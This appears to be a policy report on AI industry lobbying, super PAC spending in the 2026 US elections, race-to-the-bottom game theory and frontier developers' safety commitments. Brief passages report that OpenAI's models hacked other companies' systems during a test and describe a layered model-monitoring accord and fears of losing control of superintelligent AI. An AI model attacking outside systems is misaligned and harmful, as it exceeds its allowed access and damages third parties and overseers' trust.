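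Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had 88 of them. By the second quarter it had 111, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

A company's lobbying total covers every issue it lobbies on, which for Meta includes privacy, online safety and trade. The filings list topics but not the company's position on them. Anthropic lobbies on safety standards and its chief executive has asked Congress for binding rules, so Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety, overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". But Wei and colleagues note that many companies support regulation much less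 in private than in public. One congressional staffer told them that trade associations generally lobby against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore endorse rules under its own name while its trade association lobbies against them.

These sums are tiny for companies of this size. They are also small compared with the more than $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and similar election groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). If lobbyists could simply buy votes in Congress, companies with billions at stake would presumably spend much more.

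Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help politicians who already agree with them, by doing research, drafting text and counting votes. A senator with a small staff and dozens of subjects to cover can do more on the issues where free help is available. Companies can provide that help on AI every week, while most of the public provides none.

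The side with more money doesn't reliably win, though. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner et al., 2009) followed 98 issues in Washington and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Rich organisations often opposed each other, and the side that wanted to keep existing policy usually won. That tendency favours opponents of a frontier AI law, who only need to stop it from passing.

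### Supplying information

Developers have most of the facts about AI models that legislators and regulators need. Companies can use this advantage without lying, by publishing flattering examples, keeping quiet about training data, or answering officials' questions slowly.

Companies can also make true claims that serve their interests. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) examines how companies talk about evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do. Companies promise to add safeguards if a test shows a dangerous ability, and they describe the tests as rigorous enough to support such promises. When legislators propose binding rules, however, companies point out that the science of testing is young. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, a California safety bill, Anthropic called this "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Companies propose more research into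 testing instead, which makes their voluntary promises look more credible and delays legislation.

Yew and Judge found a similar pattern with open models, which anyone can download and modify. Google told the European Union that open-source software was critical to innovation and that the AI Act should not cover it. The final law exempts many open systems, though not those in high-risk uses.

Yew and Judge catalogue arguments and incentives, but they don't estimate how many rules the arguments weakened, and they say the safety methods may work well. The two claims about testing can both be true, since a test may be good enough to make a company cautious but too unreliable to decide whether the company has broken the law. The Institute for Security and Technology, which doesn't build AI models, reached much the same view of testing in 2026.

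How companies respond to specific bills is better evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary testing agreements with the federal government in August 2024, while much of the technology industry was fighting California's SB 1047. The bill covered only the most advanced models of the largest companies, and companies still differed over it. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The governor vetoed it.

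Some fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested part of this. US agencies normally have to invite public comments before making a rule, and anyone can submit one. The researchers collected comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information, removed duplicates and those under two pages, and used an AI model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

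Companies cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations cited between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many sources as individual companies did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies, which relied mostly on websites. Trade associations cited laws and court cases more than three times as often as companies did, which suggests that companies leave legal arguments to their associations.

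Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone are probably not how companies gain an information advantage. That seems right, but counting citations can miss the most valuable information. A developer can describe how its unreleased model behaves without citing a source, and no university could supply the same facts. Companies can also share what they know in private meetings, which the study doesn't cover.

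### Funding research

Regulators who distrust companies can turn to academics, but companies fund many of them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) argues that industry is already manipulating research on social media, search engines and AI, and that universities have weak defences against it. Researchers in these fields often have to disclose less about their funding than researchers in other fields.

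A company can influence research without bribing anyone. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a company can find academics who sincerely hold convenient views and support them with grants, professorships or seats on advisory boards. Even if they are all honest, officials will hear more from their side of the debate. Access to computing power has a similar effect. Few universities can afford the equipment to study the largest models, so researchers have a reason to choose projects that a company will help with.

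Companies also fund research that could embarrass them. Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have contributed to an AI Safety Fund that gives independent researchers grants to study dangerous capabilities. Without that money, researchers might do less safety work, so a ban on industry funding could leave regulators knowing even less. More public money is probably the better remedy, and Wei and colleagues recommend it in the form of independent funding.

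### Hiring officials

Companies can also hire the people who write or enforce the rules. Cédric O, formerly France's digital minister, joined the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. In Washington, a top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI forum for senators, though nobody has shown that the hire was the reason.

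Former officials bring the companies that hire them contacts and an understanding of how a rule came about. The prospect of a job may matter more than the job, since a regulator who hopes to work for a company next year has a reason not to anger it now. The people Wei and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how serious this was in 2024. Some thought it would get worse once AI rules existed, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them.

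Companies sometimes also pay for technical staff inside government. These staff can prevent unworkable rules, and the former congressional staffer thought they also made the most extreme regulations less likely. Whether that counts as expertise or influence depends partly on whether those regulations would have been a good idea.

### Why capture is hard to prove

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the most ambitious attempt so far to map all these channels. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. It describes the situation as an emergency.

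The number depends heavily on how Birhane and colleagues chose and read the articles. Experts picked 25 from their own reading about AI regulation, and the other 75 came from a systematic search of Reuters coverage. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group and 3% of the second. Two people labelled each article separately, and at first they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100, though they later settled most of their differences by discussion. The list of mechanisms also includes breaking copyright law and exaggerating what AI can do, both of which a company can do without changing any rules. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture occurs.

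Wei and colleagues' definition is stricter and hard to satisfy, as the EU's exemption for open models shows. Google asked for an exemption, but nonprofit groups such as Creative Commons also wanted lighter rules for open models, and legislators may have agreed with them on the merits. Governments may also favour an industry because they depend on its investment, even if nobody lobbies them. To establish capture, a critic would have to show that company influence caused the exemption and that the public is worse off as a result. People disagree about the second point as much as the first. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation.

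Agencies can also discuss a group's comments without acting on them. Alexander Love (2026), whose work Tran and colleagues discuss, studied 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them. But Jason and Susan Yackee found in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) that business comments influenced final rules more than other comments did. Both findings can be true because a group can have most of its requests rejected and still have more influence than other commenters.

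In 2024, most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Excluding companies would still be a mistake, since a regulator who never talks to developers will write rules that don't work. Regulators need a way to check what developers tell them, which is why Wei and colleagues want more technical experts in government. Britain's AI Security Institute has such experts and tests models itself. But as Yew and Judge point out, it often doesn't publish its results or reveal whether companies acted on them, so the public can't check the institute's work.

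## What AI money did in the 2026 US elections

Besides lobbying legislators, donors can try to influence who gets elected, mainly through super PACs. These political committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Super PACs focused on AI spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress in 2026, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). More than a quarter of that money was spent on one candidate for the House of Representatives, who lost in a primary, the vote in which a party picks its candidate.

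### How a single-issue super PAC works

A single-issue super PAC tries to get members of both parties to vote its way on one subject, whereas most super PACs want a particular party or candidate to win. It builds up a large reserve, spends heavily against a few opponents and gives smaller sums to allies in both parties. Its donors hope that other politicians will then vote its way to avoid being opposed themselves.

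A super PAC with a reserve of $100 million can pay for only ten campaigns of $10 million, but none of the 535 voting members of Congress knows who the ten targets will be. A member with no strong views on AI would earn a little credit by sponsoring a bill on frontier models, and may decide that this isn't worth even a one-in-fifty chance of a $10 million attack. If that member stays quiet, the super PAC keeps its money and can use it to threaten the next one. The threat is much weaker if 100 members sponsor the bill together, because the same reserve comes to $1 million for each of them, which many could survive.

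*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this approach to Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC. Crypto groups spent more than $130 million on the 2024 congressional elections. About $10 million of that paid for ads that attacked Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California, without mentioning crypto. The largest sum, about $40 million, went to Ohio, where Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate's banking committee, lost his seat, and Fairshake took the credit. Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that "being anti-crypto is a good way to end your career".

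Brown might well have lost anyway, since he lost by less than four points in a state that Donald Trump won by eleven. But Fairshake's threat to spend against politicians can work even if it is doubtful that its money beat him. In July 2025 Congress passed the Genius Act, a law the crypto industry had asked for on digital currencies tied to the dollar. More than 100 House Democrats voted for it. Fear of Fairshake may explain some of those votes, but so may ordinary lobbying or a sincere belief that the rules were sensible.

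### Two networks with opposite aims

The super PAC network Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Josh Vlasto, who had long worked for Fairshake, helps run the network, according to beSpacific's *Tech Influence Watch as AI follows crypto into politics*. It has one super PAC for supporting Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission.

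Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* quotes the group's statement that "any claim that we oppose regulation is flat wrong". But according to Common Dreams, the group's nonprofit arm has opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt a White House plan that would override them.

Public First started a few months later to counter it. The network wants stronger safeguards and opposes preempting state laws until federal rules are strong enough to replace them. Anthropic gave $20 million to a related nonprofit in February 2026 (WYSU, 2026). Sledge adds that Anthropic barred the use of its money on elections, though a gift for policy work can free other donors' money for campaign ads. Amodei personally gave $1 million. Public First supports Democrats through Jobs and Democracy PAC and Republicans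 through Defending Our Values.

So a politician who supported strict rules could expect help from one part of the AI industry as well as attacks from another, unlike crypto's critics in 2024, who had no such ally. Meta was separately funding super PACs in Texas and California, and it joined Google in backing another, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

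### The New York primary

New York's 12th District, in Manhattan, is so Democratic that the party's primary usually decides who represents it. Its congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and eight candidates were running to replace him. One of them, Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI developers, and promised to pursue AI rules in Congress. Leading the Future made him its first target.

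Its early ads attacked Bores for his past work at the data company Palantir. By the time he sent the network a letter alleging that the ads contained false statements and demanding that it stop, Think Big had bought a second ad for $326,000 (City & State, 2026). The network's own donors include leaders of Palantir (Campaign Legal Center, *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*), which made this an odd line of attack, but an ad that attacked Bores for wanting to regulate AI might have won him votes. Both networks behaved similarly in Texas, where The Texas Tribune (2026) found super PACs with generic names running ads that didn't mention AI. Any legislator who followed the news still knew why the networks were spending the money.

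Public totals for the race differ widely, mostly because they count different groups. Super PACs must report late spending, with a running total, to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) within a day or two. In the FEC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), Think Big reported spending $6.46 million against Bores by about 9 June, two weeks before the vote. Jobs and Democracy PAC reported $3.9 million in his favour in its matching FEC report. Both kept spending. Think Big finished at $8.16 million, according to Transformer's *Think Big*, which tallies the filings.

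Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending at $21.3 million, which implies that Public First spent about $13.1 million. Sataua and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, both put Public First's spending at about $15 million. Double counting could explain the difference. Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*, White's spending tracker, lists six ad purchases of exactly $294,142 by Jobs and Democracy PAC in three days, and some may be repeat reports of the same purchase. The higher totals include more groups, among them a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, which City & State (2026) counts on Bores's side.

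| Total for the race | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $21.3 million | Both networks, for and against Bores | Sledge |
| About $23 million | The same, with a higher figure for Public First | Sataua; Stan |
| About $26 million | Larsen's super PAC as well | City & State |
| More than $40 million | All outside money in the race | Sataua |

By any of these counts, AI groups spent more to help Bores than to stop him. He still finished second to Micah Lasher on 23 June. Lasher was Nadler's chosen successor and campaigned on housing, the cost of living and his long record in Democratic politics, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. With those advantages, Lasher could have won even if AI groups had spent nothing.

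Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target, Bores, without gaining an opponent of regulation. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that Lasher rebuffed both camps after he won. Bores said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Having lost, he has reason to think so, but AI did become more prominent over the following months.

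The race also distorts the national figures, because an attack on one Democrat in a primary counts as help for the others. White counts $50.2 million of AI spending that helped Democrats and $28.8 million that helped Republicans, which makes the industry look as if it favoured Democrats. The fight over Bores accounts for between two-fifths and half of the Democratic total.

### The general election

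After the primaries, both networks spent much more cautiously. They had spent $50.7 million by then, but The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) put their general election spending at only $8.5 million by late October. By Sledge's count, just 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future still had $34 million at that point. Campaign-finance experts told Sledge that the networks had realised how much the public disliked AI and data centres. According to Stan, OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

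The competitive race that drew the most AI money was for the Senate in South Carolina, where American Mission and a super PAC that promotes data centres spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%. In Montana, American Mission spent about $590,000 on Aaron Flint, another Republican, who also lost.

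Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but its own record was mixed. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it spent $600,000 in Colorado against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman who lost his seat. In Florida, Public First spent about $857,000 supporting a Republican, Scott Singer, while Leading the Future spent a smaller sum supporting his opponent, the Democratic incumbent Jared Moskowitz, who won. In the closest races, most of the Republicans backed by either network lost.

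Republicans were losing that night regardless of who paid for their ads, and Democrats took both houses of Congress. *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* (Gioino, 2026) describes defeats for Elon Musk's candidate in Texas and for two billionaire candidates. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes the Democratic victories partly to anger over data centres. That anger could have hurt Graham in particular, since her opponent campaigned on it, but a South Carolina Republican with no AI money might have lost too.

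A super PAC's success rate is not much help either, because its managers choose the races. Fairshake's side won 86 of the 93 races it entered in 2026. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. A super PAC that spends only on candidates in trouble can also look less effective than it is, because most of them may lose even if every ad helps.

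Experiments avoid this problem by choosing at random which voters a campaign contacts. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 of them in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) and found an average effect of about zero on whom people voted for in general elections. Campaigns did persuade some voters in primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party and voters know less about them. Most of the experiments tested leaflets, phone calls and visits rather than television, so they don't show how well a $5 million advertising campaign works. They do suggest that the networks were right to spend most of their money before the summer.

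### Did legislators back down?

The spending is meant to frighten legislators as well as to change who wins. If it does frighten them, its main effect is on legislators whom no super PAC ever attacks, and that effect would show up as bills that nobody introduces, weaker drafts or missing co-sponsors.

Nobody seems to have documented a case in which a sponsor dropped or softened an AI bill because of the super PACs. This is only weak evidence that none did, since a legislator who gave in would have little reason to admit it. A better test would compare retiring members of Congress with similar members who are running again. A super PAC can't threaten someone who is leaving, so if fear of the super PACs matters, the retiring members should be more willing to sponsor strict AI bills.

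The RAISE Act is the closest example of a softened bill. Bores didn't retreat after Leading the Future announced its campaign against him, but about a month later, in December 2025, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the bill after negotiating changes that made it milder. However, technology companies were also lobbying her directly, and President Trump had just ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws.

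Other evidence suggests the threat has been weak so far. California, New York and Illinois enacted their disclosure laws after Leading the Future launched. Lasher promised AI safety in the same district where Think Big was spending millions against Bores. Sledge told The Intercept's podcast that by the autumn, general election candidates were trying to present themselves as the more pro-regulation choice. But making a campaign promise is much easier than fighting over a bill, and some of those candidates may yet lose interest.

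Leading the Future may also gain more by supporting allies than by threatening opponents. Think Big spent over $1.1 million supporting Ritchie Torres and nearly $1 million supporting Joseph Morelle, both Democratic congressmen from New York. Sledge suggests that the spending on safe seats may be meant to buy "a few friends in Congress", because a few members who can block a bill are sometimes as useful as the many needed to pass one. A friendly member of the right committee could delay a bill for months without casting a noticeable vote.

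Crypto's experience in 2026 shows the risk of making threats. The industry spent more than $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but Ohio elected him anyway. Crypto lobbyists are now trying to repair relations with Democrats and meeting "a wall of resentment", according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Faces a Blue Wave Reckoning* (2026). White argues that Fairshake's influence depended on legislators' fear, and that they now have less reason to be afraid. Leading the Future has made fewer enemies, and it ended the elections with just over $20 million. Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans, who together have given it $75 million, could easily give more before the next elections.

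## Why companies that ask for rules keep racing

On 30 November 2026 Greg Brockman, one of Leading the Future's main donors, joined OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in calling for limits on AI capabilities. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked Congress for binding rules the same day. Both companies are still building more capable models. A company can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still have good reason to race until the rule exists, though hypocrisy may also explain some of this behavior.

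### A game with two companies

Suppose two companies each choose whether to race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 8, which includes profit, safety and anything else the company cares about. If both race, each gets 4. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 1.

Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival slows down, a company scores 10 by racing and 8 by slowing down too. If the rival races, it scores 4 by racing and 1 by slowing down. So both race and score 4, although both would score 8 if they slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a collective action problem. Promising to slow down doesn't solve it, because a company that expects its rival to slow down still does better by breaking its own promise.

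Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty worth 4 on any company that races. Racing alone is then worth 6, and racing together is worth 0. Slowing down is better whether the rival slows (8 against 6) or races (1 against 0). Both companies slow down, neither pays the penalty, and each gets 8 instead of 4. A company in this position should therefore ask for a penalty on itself but keep racing until the penalty exists. Enforcement has to be reliable, because if the regulator catches only half of all racing, the expected penalty falls to 2 and neither company has a reason to stop.

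These payoffs assume that a company racing alone escapes most of the danger it creates. But a company that lost control of its own model would suffer too. Suppose this risk lowers the payoff for racing alone from 10 to 7. Each company now prefers to slow down if its rival does (8 against 7), but still prefers to race if its rival races (4 against 1). This is an assurance game, in which each company will slow down without the threat of a penalty if it is confident enough that the other will too. With these numbers, it has to think the chance of that is above 75%.

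| Outcome for one company | No penalty | Penalty of 4 for racing | No penalty, but a lone racer shares the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| It races alone | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| It slows down alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both race | 4 | 0 | 4 |

### What makes a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), allows for the fact that real companies can be more or less careful. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI avoids a disaster, which would leave every team with nothing. If there is no disaster, the losing teams still get something,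 but the more a team dislikes losing, the less it gets. Armstrong and his colleagues call this dislike enmity.

Teams generally take more risks when there are more of them, when enmity is high, and when differences in capability are small, because cutting corners is then more likely to decide the race. Surprisingly, knowing more about each other's capabilities can also increase the risk. Suppose two teams have capabilities anywhere between 0 and 1 and think losing is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose a safety level of one half, so the risk of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead, because with any more, the other team could overtake it by cutting corners. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to about 67%.

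Even in this model, more information doesn't always make things worse, because a team that can see it is far ahead can be careful with less risk of losing. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager (2023) found that the effect of information depends on the kind of race. It probably also depends on the kind of information. A company might take risks if it learns that a rival is only slightly ahead, but evidence that the rival is keeping its safety promises is reassuring.

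Not every race needs regulation. *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) modelled developers who choose between a slow, safe approach and a fast, risky one. When disaster was very likely, developers chose safety without any rules. When it was very unlikely, speed was better for everyone. Regulation helped between these extremes, where developers took risks that left them worse off as a group.

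All these models simplify a great deal. Real companies compete repeatedly, so each can match a rival's restraint or recklessness. This encourages cooperation as long as they expect to keep competing. If one company might soon gain a permanent lead by automating AI research, future retaliation matters less.

### What the companies asked for in 2026

On 28 July, employees of several frontier developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They didn't ask for a slowdown yet. They argued that the world may need to buy time once AI can automate AI research, but that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

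The statement soon had more than 1,200 signatures (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces a rough count of the share of employees who had signed: 9.8% at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind. The statement is better evidence of alarm among senior researchers than of what most employees think. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

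Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, thought the statement understated the danger. Mowshowitz also wanted stronger language, but pointed out that the mild wording let people sign without agreeing that a slowdown was already necessary. This helped win signatures but postponed the difficult disagreements.

Amodei asked for more in September. He wrote that two things had convinced him: AI was speeding up its own development, and OpenAI's models had attacked other companies' systems during a test. Amodei proposed three steps:

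- Every frontier developer takes in embedded evaluators, who check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, including China.

The White House accord of 29 September dealt mainly with checks inside each company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone involved. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The six companies already followed several of these practices, according to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026).

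None of the four layers limits how fast anyone may advance, and the accord has no penalties, so it can't change the outcome of a prisoner's dilemma. It might help in an assurance game, but only if companies learn enough from each other's audits to trust the results.

On 30 November, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. They would require outside checks and a wait between models, and he suggested that the government should be able to block training as well as releases. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

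In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They worried that people might be unable to control an AI far beyond their understanding, even if its developers had given it the right goals. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman pointed to perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, as a way to measure progress.

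They want these limits to evolve. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the statement, Downes (2026) called that a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if each company decides for itself when to raise a limit, but too harsh if someone independent decides.

### What they have done alone

Anthropic has announced several steps of its own. In October it brought in staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, as embedded evaluators. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It has also announced a 14-day wait for each new model that advances the frontier.

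Anthropic's biggest sacrifice is probably a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead.

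Outsiders can't easily check how much Anthropic gives up by delaying. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause. Anthropic is also now a listed company, so shareholders could sue if it misled them about something that important. But even a real delay in pretraining leaves it free to improve and sell the models it already has.

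OpenAI also paused training for a time, but in response to an accident. Altman told a podcast that the July breach, in which OpenAI's models hacked other companies, forced the company to stop. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its work from inside the company. It has also kept releasing products. Basu reports that on the day of the White House accord, it presented tools meant to make AI more independent.

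### Which game are they playing?

We can't tell from companies' racing which game they are in, because two companies that expect each other to race will do so in both games. How a company acts when it is confident that its rivals will slow down would be more useful evidence, but so far no frontier developer has had much reason for such confidence.

The voluntary pauses are weak evidence for the assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, no company should slow down alone, yet Anthropic and OpenAI both did so briefly. They may have thought that carrying on would endanger their own companies. But a pause of a few weeks does a company far less harm than falling permanently behind, so we can't infer much from it about how either company would act if it had more to lose.

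Which game the companies are in also depends on the danger. An AI that escaped human control would threaten its developer along with everyone else, whereas layoffs and many cyberattacks mostly hurt other people. So the same two companies could be in an assurance game over loss of control and a prisoner's dilemma over cybersecurity.

Companies may also keep racing because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagined a developer that thinks fast development has about an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and a 60% chance in anyone else's. That developer would expect stopping alone to make a good outcome less likely. Every developer can believe this about itself, but they can't all be right.

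In an assurance game, one company that sees little danger to itself can also make the others race. Suppose a cautious company values racing alone at 7, while a confident rival values it at 10. The confident company will race whatever the other does, so the cautious one has to race too. An enforced penalty of 4 for racing would make both slow down. A legislator who can't tell which game the companies are in should therefore plan for the prisoner's dilemma, as long as enforcement itself doesn't do too much damage.

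### Pressure from investors

Frontier developers need huge sums for computing power, and their investors expect a return. When a company is listed on the stock market, as Anthropic has been since 19 November, its share price shows publicly each day what investors think of its decisions. A falling price makes it more expensive to raise money and reduces the value of employees' shares, which may lead some employees to join a faster competitor.

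In September Altman said OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he expected a listing to make those decisions harder. But staying private doesn't remove the pressure, since OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time, according to Basu.

The law gives Anthropic some room to resist. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of other people the company affects. The company also warned in its leaked prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so investors had reason to expect that safety would sometimes cost them money. Its share price rose on the day it announced the six-week delay, which suggests that investors can accept a short delay,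 though they might not accept one of six months.

Investors who own shares in several AI companies have less reason to want a race. If the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma were profits and one investor owned both companies, that investor would get 16 if both slowed down, 11 if one raced alone and 8 if both raced. Large funds that own shares in most of the market are in a similar position, but they might break antitrust law if they pressed rival companies to slow down together.

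### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately agreed to hold back their next models for six months, a court might treat them like any other competitors who conspired to limit what customers could buy. Violations can be crimes, and customers who suffer losses can sue for three times the amount they lost.

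Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law if they agree to slow down. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society that had forbidden engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that the Sherman Act does not allow the defence that competition itself is harmful. Officials also have reason to be suspicious of agreements to go slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled.

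Under antitrust law, companies could more easily defend a narrow agreement on safety tests than an agreement on the pace of development, though nobody knows exactly what courts would allow. Amodei wrote in September that some kinds of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July statement, also named antitrust as one obstacle.

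American courts protect companies that jointly ask the government for a law, even one that would limit competition. A public request for regulation is therefore one of the few things rival developers can safely do together about the pace of AI. Congress could go further by exempting certain safety agreements from antitrust law, or by requiring a slowdown. But antitrust law doesn't excuse every failure to act, because a company can still slow down alone, publish its safety tests or support a strict bill.

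### Are the requests sincere?

A company caught in a prisoner's dilemma would sincerely ask for binding rules. But a company that wanted to hold back its competitors or look responsible might make the same request.

Trump's adviser David Sacks calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that testing and auditing have fixed costs that large developers can absorb and small ones can't. If compliance cost $50 million a year, for example, that would be 0.1% of sales for a company that sells $50 billion worth of AI, but half the sales of a start-up that sells $100 million worth. Sacks adds that such a system couldn't work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

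Legislators can partly answer Sacks's objection by exempting smaller developers. Lawfare discusses provisions that apply only to companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more, although start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the costs. Exemptions can also leave dangerous models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about smaller models too, particularly those that users can download and strip of their safeguards.

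Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* made a similar charge against large AI companies before the 2026 proposals. Some of Anthropic's requests clearly suit its business. Willison (2026) reports that Amodei wants a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. A crackdown could keep dangerous abilities from spreading, but it would also protect Anthropic from cheaper imitators. Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on models that anyone can download.

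Dave Karpf objects on different grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which already does much of what it wants the government to require, and that an industry shouldn't design its own supervision. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, similarly wants regulation but warns against leaving it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

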